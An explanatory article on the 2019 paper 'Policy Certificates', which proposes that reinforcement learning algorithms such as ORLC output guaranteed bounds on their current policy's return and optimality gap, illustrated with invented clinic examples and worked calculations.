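# Policy certificates for accountable reinforcement learning (Dann, Li, Wei and Brunskill, 2019)

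## Why should a learning system report how good its current policy is?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Researchers have used it to build champion-level game players, and many would like to use it to choose medical treatments or school exercises. But while such a system is learning, its performance can swing widely, with little warning to the people who rely on it. Policy certificates, a proposed remedy, are numbers that the system outputs before each run of decisions. They give a range for the average performance of its current policy, or way of choosing actions, and a limit on how far that average falls short of the best possible. A doctor could then step in when the numbers look poor.

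*Policy Certificates*, by Christoph Dann, Lihong Li, Wei Wei and Emma Brunskill, introduced the idea. They presented the paper orally at the 36th International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 9 to 15 June 2019), and it appears on pages 1507 to 1516 of the proceedings. Dann did part of the work as an intern at Google.

### Each patient is an episode

A clinic might use a learning system to adjust blood pressure medication for patients who each come for ten visits. The *state* is the patient's readings and side effects at a visit. The *action* is the system's choice to keep the dose, change it, or switch to another drug. The *reward* is a number that measures the result, here 1 if the patient's blood pressure is in the target range at the next check and 0 if it isn't. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state, and an *episode* is one patient's full course of ten visits.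 These terms are standard, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains them with similar medical examples.

Most of the theory assumes that the problem is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Its size is given by the number of states $S$, actions $A$ and steps per episode $H$. If the clinic sorts its patients' conditions into 20 states, then with three actions and ten visits, $S = 20$, $A = 3$ and $H = 10$.

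The *return* of a policy $\pi$ is the sum of rewards that it earns in an episode on average:

$$\rho^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

In the clinic, a policy's return is the expected number of good visits out of ten. If the best possible policy has a return of 8 and the policy used for patient $k$ has a return of 6, the difference between them, $\Delta_k = \rho^\star - \rho^{\pi_k}$, is 2. This difference is called the *optimality gap*.

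The clinic sees only one patient's count of good visits, which is a very noisy clue, and not the 8 or the 6. If each visit went well independently with probability 0.6, about one patient in six would still have eight or more good visits. Under the best policy, with probability 0.8 per visit, about one in eight would have six or fewer. Averaging over many patients would fix this if the policy stayed the same, but a learning system keeps changing its policy, in some algorithms after every patient, so the clinic may get only one count per policy. The best return is even harder to estimate, because it belongs to a policy that the clinic may never have run.

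### Why performance drops while the system learns

A system that always repeated what had worked so far would never find out whether something else works better. So it has to *explore*, or try actions whose results are still uncertain. A common way to do this is *optimism*, where the system picks the action whose value could be the highest given the data so far.

Suppose 50 patients in the same state have taken drug A, with decent results, and three have taken drug B, with mixed results. Error bars shrink roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so B's is about four times as wide as A's. B's average looks worse, but the top of its error bar may well lie above A's, and then an optimistic system gives the next patient B. If B proves useless, the return drops from 6 to perhaps 2 from one patient to the next. The system is working as its designers intended, but nobody could have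 told from the earlier patients' results, which looked fine, that this patient's treatment would be an experiment.

Performance can also drop because of the patient. Someone with a rare combination of conditions may land in states where the system has almost no data, and a policy that works well for most people can then do little better than guessing. Dann and colleagues start from the swings in performance that exploration causes. They argue that existing algorithms are of limited use in healthcare because they reveal so little about the current policy before running it. Their motivation also extends beyond medicine. Someone who lets an algorithm learn a trading strategy would want to know how much money the learning could cost. In customer service, a regional outage can suddenly bring a call center many callers of a kind its dialogue system has rarely handled.

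### What regret and PAC bounds leave out

Learning algorithms did come with guarantees before 2019, and some of those guarantees were strong. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, compared the main types, all of which are statements about the sequence of optimality gaps $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \Delta_3, \dots$

*Regret* is the sum of the gaps over the first $T$ episodes:

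$$R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \Delta_k$$

A regret bound limits this sum, either on average or with high probability. For most problems of interest, the worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average gap per patient shrinks toward zero while the total keeps rising. If the bound for the clinic were exactly $\sqrt{T}$, it would allow 12 of the first 10,000 patients to get the worst possible treatment (a gap of 8), and 125 of the first million. The 2017 paper notes that even with an optimal regret bound, an algorithm could give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients.

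A *PAC bound* (short for "probably approximately correct") counts bad episodes instead of adding up gaps. The user chooses a size $\varepsilon$ for the gaps that matter and a small failure probability $\delta$. With $N_\varepsilon$ for the number of episodes whose gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, the guarantee reads

$$\mathbb{P}\big(N_\varepsilon > F(S, A, H, 1/\varepsilon, \log(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta$$

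where $F$ is a polynomial. A PAC bound tells severe complications apart from minor side effects, which regret can't do. But it places no limit at all on gaps below $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ set to one visit, an algorithm could cost every patient half a good visit forever and still satisfy the bound. Many PAC algorithms behave much like this in practice, since they stop learning once they have found a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

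Dann and colleagues proved in 2017 that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ and expected regret that grows more slowly than $T$ on every problem. Suppose an algorithm chooses between two drugs for each patient, and the first drug is slightly better. A finite PAC bound requires the algorithm to stop using the second drug after a limited number of trials. But if the second drug were actually better, it could still look worse in those trials by bad luck. The algorithm would then have some chance of abandoning the better drug and losing a little with every later patient.

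Their way around this was the *Uniform-PAC bound*, which limits the number of bad episodes for every $\varepsilon$ at once:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{there is an } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ with } N_\varepsilon > F(S, A, H, 1/\varepsilon, \log(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta$$

An algorithm that satisfies a bound of this kind at the usual rates also has a PAC bound at every level and, with high probability, converges to the best policy and satisfies a regret bound. The impossibility result concerns expected regret, which averages over the failures too, so it doesn't apply to a regret bound that may fail with probability $\delta$.

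So by 2017 there was a guarantee that combined most of what theorists wanted. It still doesn't help the doctor with the next patient. Here are three invented clinics, with the gaps for their first ten patients:

| Clinic | Gaps for patients 1 to 10 | Sum of gaps | Gaps above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 1 |
| South | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0 | 6 | 1 |
| East | 0.6 for every patient | 6 | 0 |

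All three clinics have the same regret over the ten patients. Counting the gaps above 1 distinguishes East from the other two, but no choice of $\varepsilon$ distinguishes North from South, because they have the same gaps in a different order. A regret bound that holds for all $T$ does limit how much the gaps can add up to early on, but it is usually too loose for this to matter much. Even if all these bounds were perfectly tight, no one at South could learn from them that the ninth patient is about to lose six good visits.

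They are also very far from tight at this scale. The 2017 paper's own algorithm, called UBEV, has a Uniform-PAC bound of order

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{1 + \varepsilon S^2 A,\; S\}$$

For the clinic, with $\varepsilon = 1$, this comes to about 12 million patients, before constants and logarithmic factors. No clinic will treat that many, so the bound would hold even if every patient did badly. This is a worst-case figure, and Brunskill notes on her research page that reinforcement learning does far better in practice, but a doctor can't act on either the bound or that observation when treating a particular patient.

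Dann et al. drew the same distinction in a post for the Stanford AI Lab. From the existing bounds, a user can learn how often an algorithm may act badly, but not when. With certificates, they try to provide that missing information.

### When the data come from people

Knowing how good the current policy is doesn't matter much when an algorithm learns inside a simulator, where a terrible game of Go wastes only a little computer time. Brunskill's research is mostly about settings where mistakes have more serious consequences. On 1 November 2018, seven months before the ICML paper appeared, she spoke in New York about reinforcement learning for high-stakes domains. The abstract, in Columbia Engineering's *NY Data Science Seminar Series Presents* (2018), describes policy certificates as a step towards the guarantees and transparency that people would need to deploy such systems with confidence.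 The following March, in her talk *Better Reinforcement Learning for Human in the Loop Systems*, Brunskill (2019) described work towards "transparent, accountable" methods that interact beneficially with people.

Brunskill gave the fullest answer on 27 February 2020, in a talk on "human-focused" reinforcement learning listed as Georgia Tech's *GVU Center Brown Bag* (2020). She said that the famous successes relied on simulators, which make it easy to run millions of attempts. There is no good simulator of human physiology or of how people learn, and gathering real data affects real people, so a tutoring system can't reach a good policy by first failing to teach fractions to a million children. She had run classroom studies with around 1,000 to 1,200 students, which took a great deal of work but produced almost no data compared with what a Go-playing program uses. She also said that people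 in companies were willing to share old data with her but wouldn't deploy a new policy unless they were fairly sure that it beat the old one, and they asked what assurances she could offer.

Researchers can sometimes use old records instead of new experiments to evaluate a policy. Brunskill and her collaborators used data from about 11,000 players of an online fractions game to find a policy for ordering the levels. They estimated that it would raise persistence by 30%, then confirmed the gain with about 2,000 more players. But when a policy makes several decisions in sequence, the number of matching records falls quickly. In the talk, Brunskill gave an example from intensive care, where judging a new treatment policy directly requires patients whose doctors made the same choices, first on ventilation, then on sedation, then on blood pressure drugs. By the third choice, only five or six patients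 were left. A learning system that has just changed its policy similarly has few or no past patients who received exactly the treatment it is about to give.

Gazi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the risk of harming people, burdening them or driving them away still limits exploration in systems that deal with people. Several recent clinical trials have used reinforcement learning to decide, for instance, when to send a health prompt to someone's phone. If the system explores by sending a prompt at a bad time, the person may delete the app.

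Brunskill still works on the same problem. According to AISTATS's *Keynote* (2026), the page for her invited talk on 3 May at a conference on AI and statistics, her group develops systems that learn from few samples and make robust decisions, motivated by healthcare and education. She is an associate professor at Stanford and an associate director at its Causal Science Center, and her lab belongs to AI Safety @Stanford.

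*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a recent paper from Brunskill's group, comes close to the idea of a certificate. It presents two methods for computing confidence intervals for the return of a new policy before it is deployed, using historical data and artificial patient histories from a generative model. One method gives an interval for patients who start in the same state, such as the same stage of a disease, and the other gives an interval for the whole population. Both were tested on simulated inventory, robotics and sepsis problems and on real hospital records. The setting is easier than that of the 2019 paper in one respect, because the policy is fixed during evaluation. In the 2019 paper, the algorithm had to compute a policy and an interval for it from the same data.

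## What does a policy certificate promise, and how is it computed?

A policy certificate has two parts. The *return certificate* is the range for the policy's return, say 4.5 to 7 good visits out of ten. The *optimality certificate* is the limit on its optimality gap, say 3 visits. Because a program could output such numbers without justification, Dann and colleagues set a standard for when they count as a guarantee.

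### The IPOC bound

The standard is called an IPOC bound, short for "individual policy certificates". Before each episode $k$, and after seeing any context such as the patient's background, the algorithm outputs a policy $\pi_k$, an interval $I_k$ and a number $\varepsilon_k$. For a chosen failure probability $\delta$, two conditions must both hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$. One of them is validity:

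$$\rho_k(\pi_k) \in I_k \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_k \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every episode } k$$

The return carries a subscript $k$ here because the context can change the problem from one patient to the next. The other condition limits the size of the certificates, and an algorithm can satisfy it in either of two versions. A *cumulative IPOC bound* limits their sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \varepsilon_k \le F(W, T, \delta) \quad \text{for every } T$$

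A *mistake IPOC bound* limits how many of them exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$ (written without a subscript):

$$\big|\{k : \varepsilon_k > \varepsilon\}\big| \le F(W, \varepsilon, \delta) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

$W$ stands for properties of the problem, such as the number of states.

Validity must hold for all episodes at once. If a clinic computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval for each of 10,000 patients, about 500 of the intervals would be wrong. With $\delta = 0.05$, an IPOC bound requires a 95% chance that every certificate is correct, for these patients and all later ones. The definition doesn't limit how many certificates could be wrong in the other 5% of runs, and the clinic couldn't tell from the output that it was in one of them.

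Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. An algorithm could make every certificate valid by reporting for each patient that the return lies between 0 and 10 and that the gap is at most 10, or it could meet the size condition by issuing a certificate of 0 to everyone. Meeting both conditions is hard because a valid certificate equals the true gap plus the amount by which the certificate overstates it. Neither part can be negative, so a limit on the certificates limits both. The algorithm therefore has to find good policies and collect enough evidence to show that they are good.

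Finding a good policy can be much easier than knowing that it is good. Suppose a clinic gives every patient treatment A, which works 60% of the time and is the best treatment available. The clinic's regret is zero. But it has never tried treatment B and can't rule out that B always works, so no valid optimality certificate can fall below 0.4. The sum of the certificates therefore grows by at least 0.4 with each patient. To lower the certificates, the clinic has to give B to some patients, even though A is the best treatment.

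### What the two versions imply

A cumulative IPOC bound implies a regret bound. Each gap is at most its certificate, so the sum of the gaps is at most the sum of the certificates, which is at most $F$.

It also lets the user pick out a good policy, which a regret bound doesn't. If $F = \sqrt{CT}$ for some constant $C$, the average certificate over $T$ episodes is at most $\sqrt{C/T}$, and the smallest can't be larger than the average. So by episode $C/\varepsilon^2$ the algorithm has output at least one certificate of $\varepsilon$ or less. When there is no context, the user can stop at any time and keep the policy with the smallest certificate so far. With only a regret bound, the common method is to pick a past policy at random, because the bound doesn't identify the good ones. When there is context, this advantage is weaker, because a small certificate for a typical patient gives little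 information about an unusual one.

Under a mistake IPOC bound, at most $F(W, \varepsilon, \delta)$ episodes have a certificate above $\varepsilon$. These include every episode whose gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, so there are at most $F(W, \varepsilon, \delta)$ of those too. Since this holds for all $\varepsilon$ simultaneously, it is a Uniform-PAC bound, and an ordinary PAC bound follows for each $\varepsilon$. The limit also means that the algorithm must output a certificate of at most $\varepsilon$ within the first $F(W, \varepsilon, \delta) + 1$ episodes.

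A mistake bound at the usual rates can also be turned into a cumulative one. Suppose that at most $C/\varepsilon^2$ certificates ever exceed $\varepsilon$. Then the largest certificate is at most $\sqrt{C}$, the second largest at most $\sqrt{C/2}$, and the $j$-th largest at most $\sqrt{C/j}$. Adding up the first $T$ of these gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \varepsilon_k \le \sum_{j=1}^{T} \sqrt{C/j} \le 2\sqrt{CT}$$

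which brings back the regret bound as well. Dann and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for logarithmic factors.

A cumulative bound doesn't imply a mistake bound. An algorithm could output a certificate of 8 for patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 for everyone else. After $T$ patients the certificates add up to about $8\sqrt{T}$, which a cumulative bound allows. But infinitely many patients get a certificate of 8, so no mistake bound can hold. Dann and colleagues showed in 2017 that regret bounds have the same weakness. The 2019 paper still includes cumulative bounds because they are the only kind that can be proved for some algorithms.

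### An older framework with a single threshold

The idea that a learning system should declare how well it will do goes back at least to *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), which shares an author, Lihong Li, with the policy certificates paper. In its framework, KWIK, the user fixes an accuracy $\varepsilon$ in advance. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within $\varepsilon$ or answer "I don't know", in which case it observes the output, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon$, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound.

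Take a biased coin, where the task is to estimate the probability of heads. A KWIK learner can answer "I don't know" for the first

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tosses and then predict the average. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ that means 185 tosses. Someone who could already act on an estimate accurate to within 0.15 learns nothing from the output at toss 100, and someone who needs 0.05 has to start again with a different $\varepsilon$. A certificate would instead report the current accuracy at every toss and keep improving. KWIK is also a framework for supervised learning, where the task is to predict outputs from inputs. Researchers used KWIK learners as components of reinforcement learning algorithms, and the resulting guarantees were only PAC bounds.

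Li and colleagues found that a KWIK learner can need to say "I don't know" far more often than a learner that may guess makes mistakes. In one of their examples, a rule outputs "yes" only if certain of $n$ yes-or-no conditions all hold, and the learner has to work out which conditions matter. A learner that may guess makes at most $n + 1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ "I don't know" answers. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers.

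Their paper also illustrates optimism with an example. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three routes, without knowing what each road costs. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a simple cost model to what it saw. The model predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent keeps taking the middle one forever, although the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner detects that its data don't determine the cost of one road on the top route. It provisionally sets that cost to zero, the most favorable value, and therefore tries the top route next.

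### Choosing between two treatments

ORLC (Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Certificates) applies the same principle to *tabular* problems, which have so few states and actions that the algorithm can keep a separate count for each state-action pair. It builds on the 2017 algorithm UBEV and adds a lower bound on how well the current policy will do.

The simplest case has one kind of patient and one decision per patient. In this example, constructed for illustration, a clinic chooses between treatments A and B, and the reward is 1 if the treatment works. A has worked for 600 of 1,000 patients and B for 50 of 100. ORLC puts a margin around each average that depends on the number of trials $n$. In the more carefully tuned version of the algorithm, from the paper's appendix, the margin is

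$$\varphi(n) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{0.52}{n}\left(1.4 \ln\ln \max\{n, e\} + \ln\frac{26\,SA\,(H+1+S)}{\delta}\right)}\right\}$$

With one state, two actions, one step and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives:

| Treatment | Trials | Average | Margin | Range | Optimality certificate if used next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.525 to 0.675 | 0.205 |
| B | 100 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.46 |

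ORLC picks the treatment whose range has the higher upper end, so the next patient gets B. The return certificate is B's range, 0.27 to 0.73, and the optimality certificate is the width of that range, 0.46. As long as the margins hold, neither treatment can be better than 0.73 and B can't be worse than 0.27, so B is at most 0.46 worse than the better treatment.

A clinician who insists on a success rate of at least 0.5 would step in here, since B is only guaranteed to reach 0.27, while A is guaranteed to reach 0.525. If the clinician gave A, the gap would be at most $0.73 - 0.525 = 0.205$. This is more than the width of A's range, because B might still be the better treatment. The width of the range equals the bound on the gap only for the treatment with the highest upper end, which is the one ORLC picks. The clinician could also set a limit on the gap. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for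 Reinforcement Learning*, recommends deploying a policy only once its optimality certificate is below a chosen tolerance.

If nobody steps in and B's average stays near 0.5, ORLC gives B to roughly 80 more patients before B's upper end drops below A's. If the averages are also the true success rates, treatment would succeed for about eight fewer of those patients than if they had received A. Meanwhile, the optimality certificate falls only from 0.46 to 0.35. When ORLC returns to A, the certificate immediately drops to 0.15.

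The margins are wider than textbook ones because they cover both treatments and stay valid however long the trial goes on. For a single average of 100 results, checked once, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard tool for such intervals) gives a 95% margin of 0.136, compared with 0.23 here. The $\ln\ln n$ term, which keeps the margins valid as the trial continues, grows very slowly. As $n$ goes from 100 to a million, it raises the expression in the large brackets by only 15%, while the division by $n$ shrinks the margin to about a hundredth of its size.

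In the margin above, $n$ counts the trials of one treatment and not all the patients so far, so ORLC can drop a bad treatment for good. In several earlier algorithms, the margin contained the logarithm of the total number of episodes. The margin of an abandoned treatment then slowly widens as other patients are treated, until the treatment's upper bound is the highest again and the algorithm tries it again. Dann and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that such algorithms try every action infinitely often, including bad ones, and so can't have a Uniform-PAC bound. These algorithms can't have a mistake IPOC bound either, for the same reason.

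### Working backwards through ten visits

When each patient comes for ten visits, the value of an action depends on everything that happens afterwards. So before each patient, ORLC first summarizes its records. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it takes the number of times $n(s,a)$ that it has used the action there, the average reward $\hat r(s,a)$, and the fraction $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ of those cases in which the patient moved on to state $s'$. It then starts at the last visit, $h = H$, and works back to the first, computing two values for every state and action:

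$$\overline{Q}_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,\overline{V}_{h+1}(s') + \overline{\psi}_h(s,a)$$

$$\underline{Q}_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,\underline{V}_{h+1}(s') - \underline{\psi}_h(s,a)$$

The upper value $\overline{Q}_h$ is an optimistic estimate of what the best policy could still earn after this action, and the lower value $\underline{Q}_h$ is a pessimistic estimate of what the current policy will earn. In their simplest form, the margins $\overline{\psi}_h$ and $\underline{\psi}_h$ are multiples of $\varphi(n(s,a))$. ORLC keeps every value between 0 and the number of visits left. In each state, it picks the action with the highest upper value. That action's two values become $\overline{V}_h(s)$ and $\underline{V}_h(s)$, which ORLC uses to calculate the values for the previous visit.

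Suppose a patient with high blood pressure is at the ninth visit, and the chosen action has an average reward of 0.5. According to the records it leads to controlled blood pressure 70% of the time, and otherwise the pressure stays high. For the tenth visit ORLC has already found a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for controlled patients and 0.3 to 0.7 for the others. With margins of 0.2 above and 0.3 below (all these numbers are invented), the ninth visit gets

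$$0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.54$$

$$0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 - 0.3 = 0.71$$

So the policy should bring between 0.71 and 1.54 good visits out of the last two.

At the first visit, the range for the patient's starting state is the return certificate, and its width is the optimality certificate. ORLC outputs both certificates with the policy before treating the patient. It then adds the new observations to its records and repeats the calculation for the next patient. When there are no records, the range is 0 to 10, so the optimality certificate is 10.

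The width of 0.83 in the example is the sum of the two margins, which total 0.5, and the average width at the next visit, 0.33. The widths at later visits are built up the same way, so, apart from the cutoffs, the optimality certificate is the sum of the margins at every state and action the patient might reach, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. The certificate is therefore small for a policy that sends patients into well-documented states and large for one that sends them into new states, even if the earlier patients all did well.

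Why does the width limit the gap? At the last visit there is no future to estimate, so both values are correct as long as the average reward is within its margin of the truth. If the values for visit $h+1$ are correct and the margins at visit $h$ are large enough, then the values for visit $h$ are correct too. The best action in a state can't be worth more than the highest upper value there, which is the one that ORLC picked. For the first visit this gives

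$$\underline{V}_1 \le \rho^{\pi_k} \le \rho^\star \le \overline{V}_1$$

The current policy's return and the best possible return lie in the same interval, so they differ by at most its width. The proof defines a single "good event", in which every average that ORLC ever computes stays within its margin, and shows that this event has probability at least $1 - \delta$. If the event occurs, every certificate is correct, so one $\delta$ covers all patients.

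### Why the lower bound is harder

Choosing a large enough margin for the upper bound is a fairly standard problem. The value of the best policy is fixed and doesn't depend on which patients have been seen, so the proof only needs to show that this value, averaged over the next states seen so far, is close to its true average. At the first of ten visits, a margin of $10\,\varphi(n)$ is enough.

The lower bound is on the value of the current policy, which ORLC chose using the same patient data it used to estimate the transitions. Suppose that, by chance, more patients than usual ended up in one particular state after a change of drug. This would distort the estimated transitions and could also influence which policy ORLC uses from that state on. The errors in the transitions would then not be independent of the values they are multiplied by. The usual inequalities for averages don't apply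 here because they assume that the quantity being averaged was fixed beforehand.

One remedy is to choose a margin that works for every possible policy value. The proof does this by bounding the error for all $2^S$ subsets of the $S$ states at the same time, which makes the part of the margin that concerns the future $2\sqrt{S}$ times as large. In the clinic with 20 states, that factor is about nine, so the lower margin at the first visit is about $81\,\varphi(n)$, compared with $10\,\varphi(n)$ for the upper one.

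The tuned version of ORLC often does better by splitting the current policy's value into the best policy's value minus a shortfall. The best policy's value is fixed, so the standard inequality applies to it. The shortfall depends on the data, but it can't be larger than $\overline{V}_{h+1} - \underline{V}_{h+1}$, which ORLC has just computed for the next visit. The extra margin needed for the shortfall therefore shrinks as the certificates shrink. ORLC computes several valid margins of this kind and uses the smallest. Some of the upper margins also use $\overline{V}_{h+1} - \underline{V}_{h+1}$, so the lower bounds that ORLC needs for its certificates also help it decide which action to try next.

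## How tight and informative are the certificates?

The width of the lower margin determines how long a user has to wait for small certificates. In the first version of their paper, from November 2018, Dann and colleagues used only the wide margin that works for every possible policy value. They proved that at most about $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes have a certificate above $\varepsilon$. This rate and those below omit constants and logarithms.

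On the hardest problems of a given size, every algorithm has at least about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes with an optimality gap above $\varepsilon$, and so at least as many valid certificates above $\varepsilon$. That left a factor of $SH$ between the two rates, which is 200 for the clinic with 20 states and ten visits. Dann et al. asked whether a better proof could remove this factor, or whether certifying good performance is harder than achieving it. They knew of a precedent in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to have labeled and can need more labels to verify its accuracy than to reach it.

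The final version answers the question for small $\varepsilon$. According to its Theorem 4, the number of episodes in which ORLC outputs a certificate above $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}$$

Once $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/(SH)$, the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term is larger and matches the lower bound. So on the hardest problems, certifying good performance to that accuracy takes no more episodes than achieving it, up to constants and logarithms. On an easier problem, certifying can take more episodes, as in the clinic that gives everyone treatment A and never tries B.

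The table shows what this means for a problem with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps, where the return is at most 5.

| $\varepsilon$ | First version, $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Final version, $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ | plus $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 million | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 50 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| 0.02 | 1.25 billion | 25 million | 25 million |
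| 0.005 | 20 billion | 400 million | 100 million |

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the new rate is only about half the old one, and nearly all of it comes from the term that doesn't match the lower bound. The new rate starts to match the lower bound at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, or 0.4% of the largest possible return, and few users would need that much accuracy. These figures are worst-case guarantees and don't predict actual performance.

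### Why computing certificates speeds up learning

The improvement comes from margins that account for how much the next state matters. Suppose a drug leads either to controlled blood pressure, worth six more good visits, or to high blood pressure, worth five. A small error in the estimated probabilities does little harm, because the two outcomes are worth almost the same. The simple margin still allows for a difference of up to nine visits. A margin based on the standard deviation of the next state's value would be much smaller. But the proof requires the values under the best policy, and the algorithm has only optimistic estimates of these, so it must add a correction for their error.

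UCBVI-BF, an algorithm that Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017, uses a correction derived in advance from a regret-like bound with several approximations. ORLC can compute one from its own output. The best policy's value lies between $\underline{V}$ and $\overline{V}$, so the optimistic estimate is off by at most $\overline{V} - \underline{V}$. One of ORLC's upper margins is therefore

$$\left(1 + \sqrt{12}\,\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2(\overline{V}_{h+1}) + \hat P\,(\overline{V}_{h+1}-\underline{V}_{h+1})^2}\,\right)\varphi(n) + 8.13\,(H-h)\,\varphi(n)^2$$

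where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the upper values over the next states seen so far.

At the first of ten visits, with $\varphi(n) = 0.01$, the simple margin is 0.10. Reaching that $\varphi(n)$ in the clinic requires about 90,000 trials of an action in one state. With a standard deviation of one visit, the formula gives 0.19 if the upper and lower values for the next visit are still 5 apart, so ORLC keeps the simple margin. If they are 0.5 apart, the formula gives 0.056. Narrower certificates thus lead to narrower margins, and ORLC can drop inferior actions sooner.

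With simple margins, each of the $H$ visits in an episode can contribute an error proportional to $H$. Variance-based margins remove one factor of $H$ from the main term, because the variances of the successive visits add up to no more than the variance of the whole episode's reward, which is at most $H^2$. The extra factor of $S$ from the lower bound now multiplies $\overline{V} - \underline{V}$, which shrinks, so this factor remains only in the $1/\varepsilon$ term.

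Dann and colleagues describe ORLC as the first algorithm for tabular problems with a minimax-optimal PAC bound, up to lower-order terms, and the first to combine one with a minimax-optimal regret bound. UCBVI-BF already had an optimal main term for regret when $H$ is at most $SA$, but a regret bound doesn't imply a PAC bound. UBEV's main PAC term is $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$. The comparison is slightly unfair to UBEV because it allows time-dependent dynamics, where a drug may work differently at the tenth visit than at the first. Without this, its main term would be $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, still $H$ times ORLC's. For the clinic, with an $\varepsilon$ of one visit, ORLC's full rate is about 1.2 million patients, compared with 12 million for UBEV.

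Andrea Zanette and Brunskill also used upper and lower value bounds in EULER, an algorithm they presented in early 2019. They aimed for a regret bound that becomes smaller on easier problems. The ORLC theorem adds PAC bounds and a limit on the certificates.

### Patients who differ

ORLC assumes that every patient poses the same problem. ORLC-SI, the version for side information, first looks at a list of numbers $x$ about the patient, such as age and kidney function. It assumes that the average reward of an action in a state is a weighted sum of these numbers, and that the transition probabilities are weighted sums too. The weights are unknown, and ORLC-SI estimates them by least squares. Its margins are proportional to

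$$\sqrt{x^\top N^{-1} x}$$

where the matrix $N$ summarizes the earlier patients who received this action in this state. If nearly all of them were young, the margin is narrow for another young patient and wide for an old one. The guarantee needs no assumption about who comes next, and even an adversary could choose the patients.

Theorem 5 gives ORLC-SI a cumulative IPOC bound of order $d\sqrt{S^3AH^4T}$, where $d$ is the number of context variables. This is much looser than the bound for ORLC. With 10 states, 40 actions, five steps and $d = 11$, the certificates may add up to $55{,}000\sqrt{T}$. No certificate can exceed 5 in this problem, so the bound is uninformative until about 121 million episodes have passed.

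ORLC-SI also has no mistake IPOC bound. Proposition 30 proves this with a two-armed bandit, a problem with one decision between two actions, in which two contexts alternate. In odd-numbered episodes, action 1 earns, say, 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4. In even-numbered episodes the rewards are swapped. Suppose ORLC-SI has learned to pick the better action in each context. Its margins contain a logarithm that grows whenever it uses an action, whatever the context. Each use of action 2 in an even episode therefore widens that action's margin for odd episodes, until ORLC-SI tries it there again. Older algorithms with a logarithm of the episode count return to abandoned treatments in the same way. This happens infinitely often, and each time the gap is 0.2, so a valid certificate for that episode must be at least 0.2.

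The retries also become rarer, because the logarithm has to grow by roughly a fixed amount before each one, so the waiting time multiplies from one retry to the next. A cumulative bound allows for such rare lapses. Dann et al. thought a mistake bound for this setting would probably require entirely different estimators and confidence bounds.

### What the simulations found

Dann and colleagues tested how closely certificates follow the true gap by running simulations on randomly generated problems, where they could compute the gap. They used no real-world data. In the tests with context, rewards were weighted sums of the context variables, as ORLC-SI assumes.

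One test had 10 states, 40 actions, five steps and ten context variables that affected the rewards. For the first 2 million episodes, four of those variables were almost always close to zero. Then they became as prominent as the others, so kinds of cases that had been rare were suddenly common. The true gap jumped, and so did the certificate. Over all 4 million episodes, the correlation between the two was 0.94. Part of that correlation may arise because gaps and certificates both start high and fall as the algorithm learns. The jump is better evidence that certificates track the gap, since it runs against that trend. The theory doesn't guarantee such tracking here, because Theorem 4 doesn't cover ORLC-SI, the algorithm tested, and the bound in Theorem 5 is still vacuous after 4 million episodes.

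Another test was a contextual bandit, with one decision per episode among 40 actions and ten context variables, some of them rarely prominent. It ran for 8 million episodes, with the context, policy and certificate changing only every 1,000 episodes to save time. The correlation between the certificate and the policy's true shortfall was 0.88. Suppose a company wants to cut its price whenever the policy is more than 0.2 worse than the best one, and does so whenever the certificate exceeds 0.2. Just over 42% of the flagged cases were truly that bad, and the rest were false alarms. The flag would add almost no information if 40% of all episodes were that bad, but a great deal if 1% were.

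To test whether certificates do more than detect unfamiliar contexts, Dann et al. ran ORLC on a bandit with 100 actions and no context. Its performance dropped now and then when it went back to a doubtful action, and its certificates rose at the same moments. A much simpler method that measures only how unusual a context is would have missed all of these drops.

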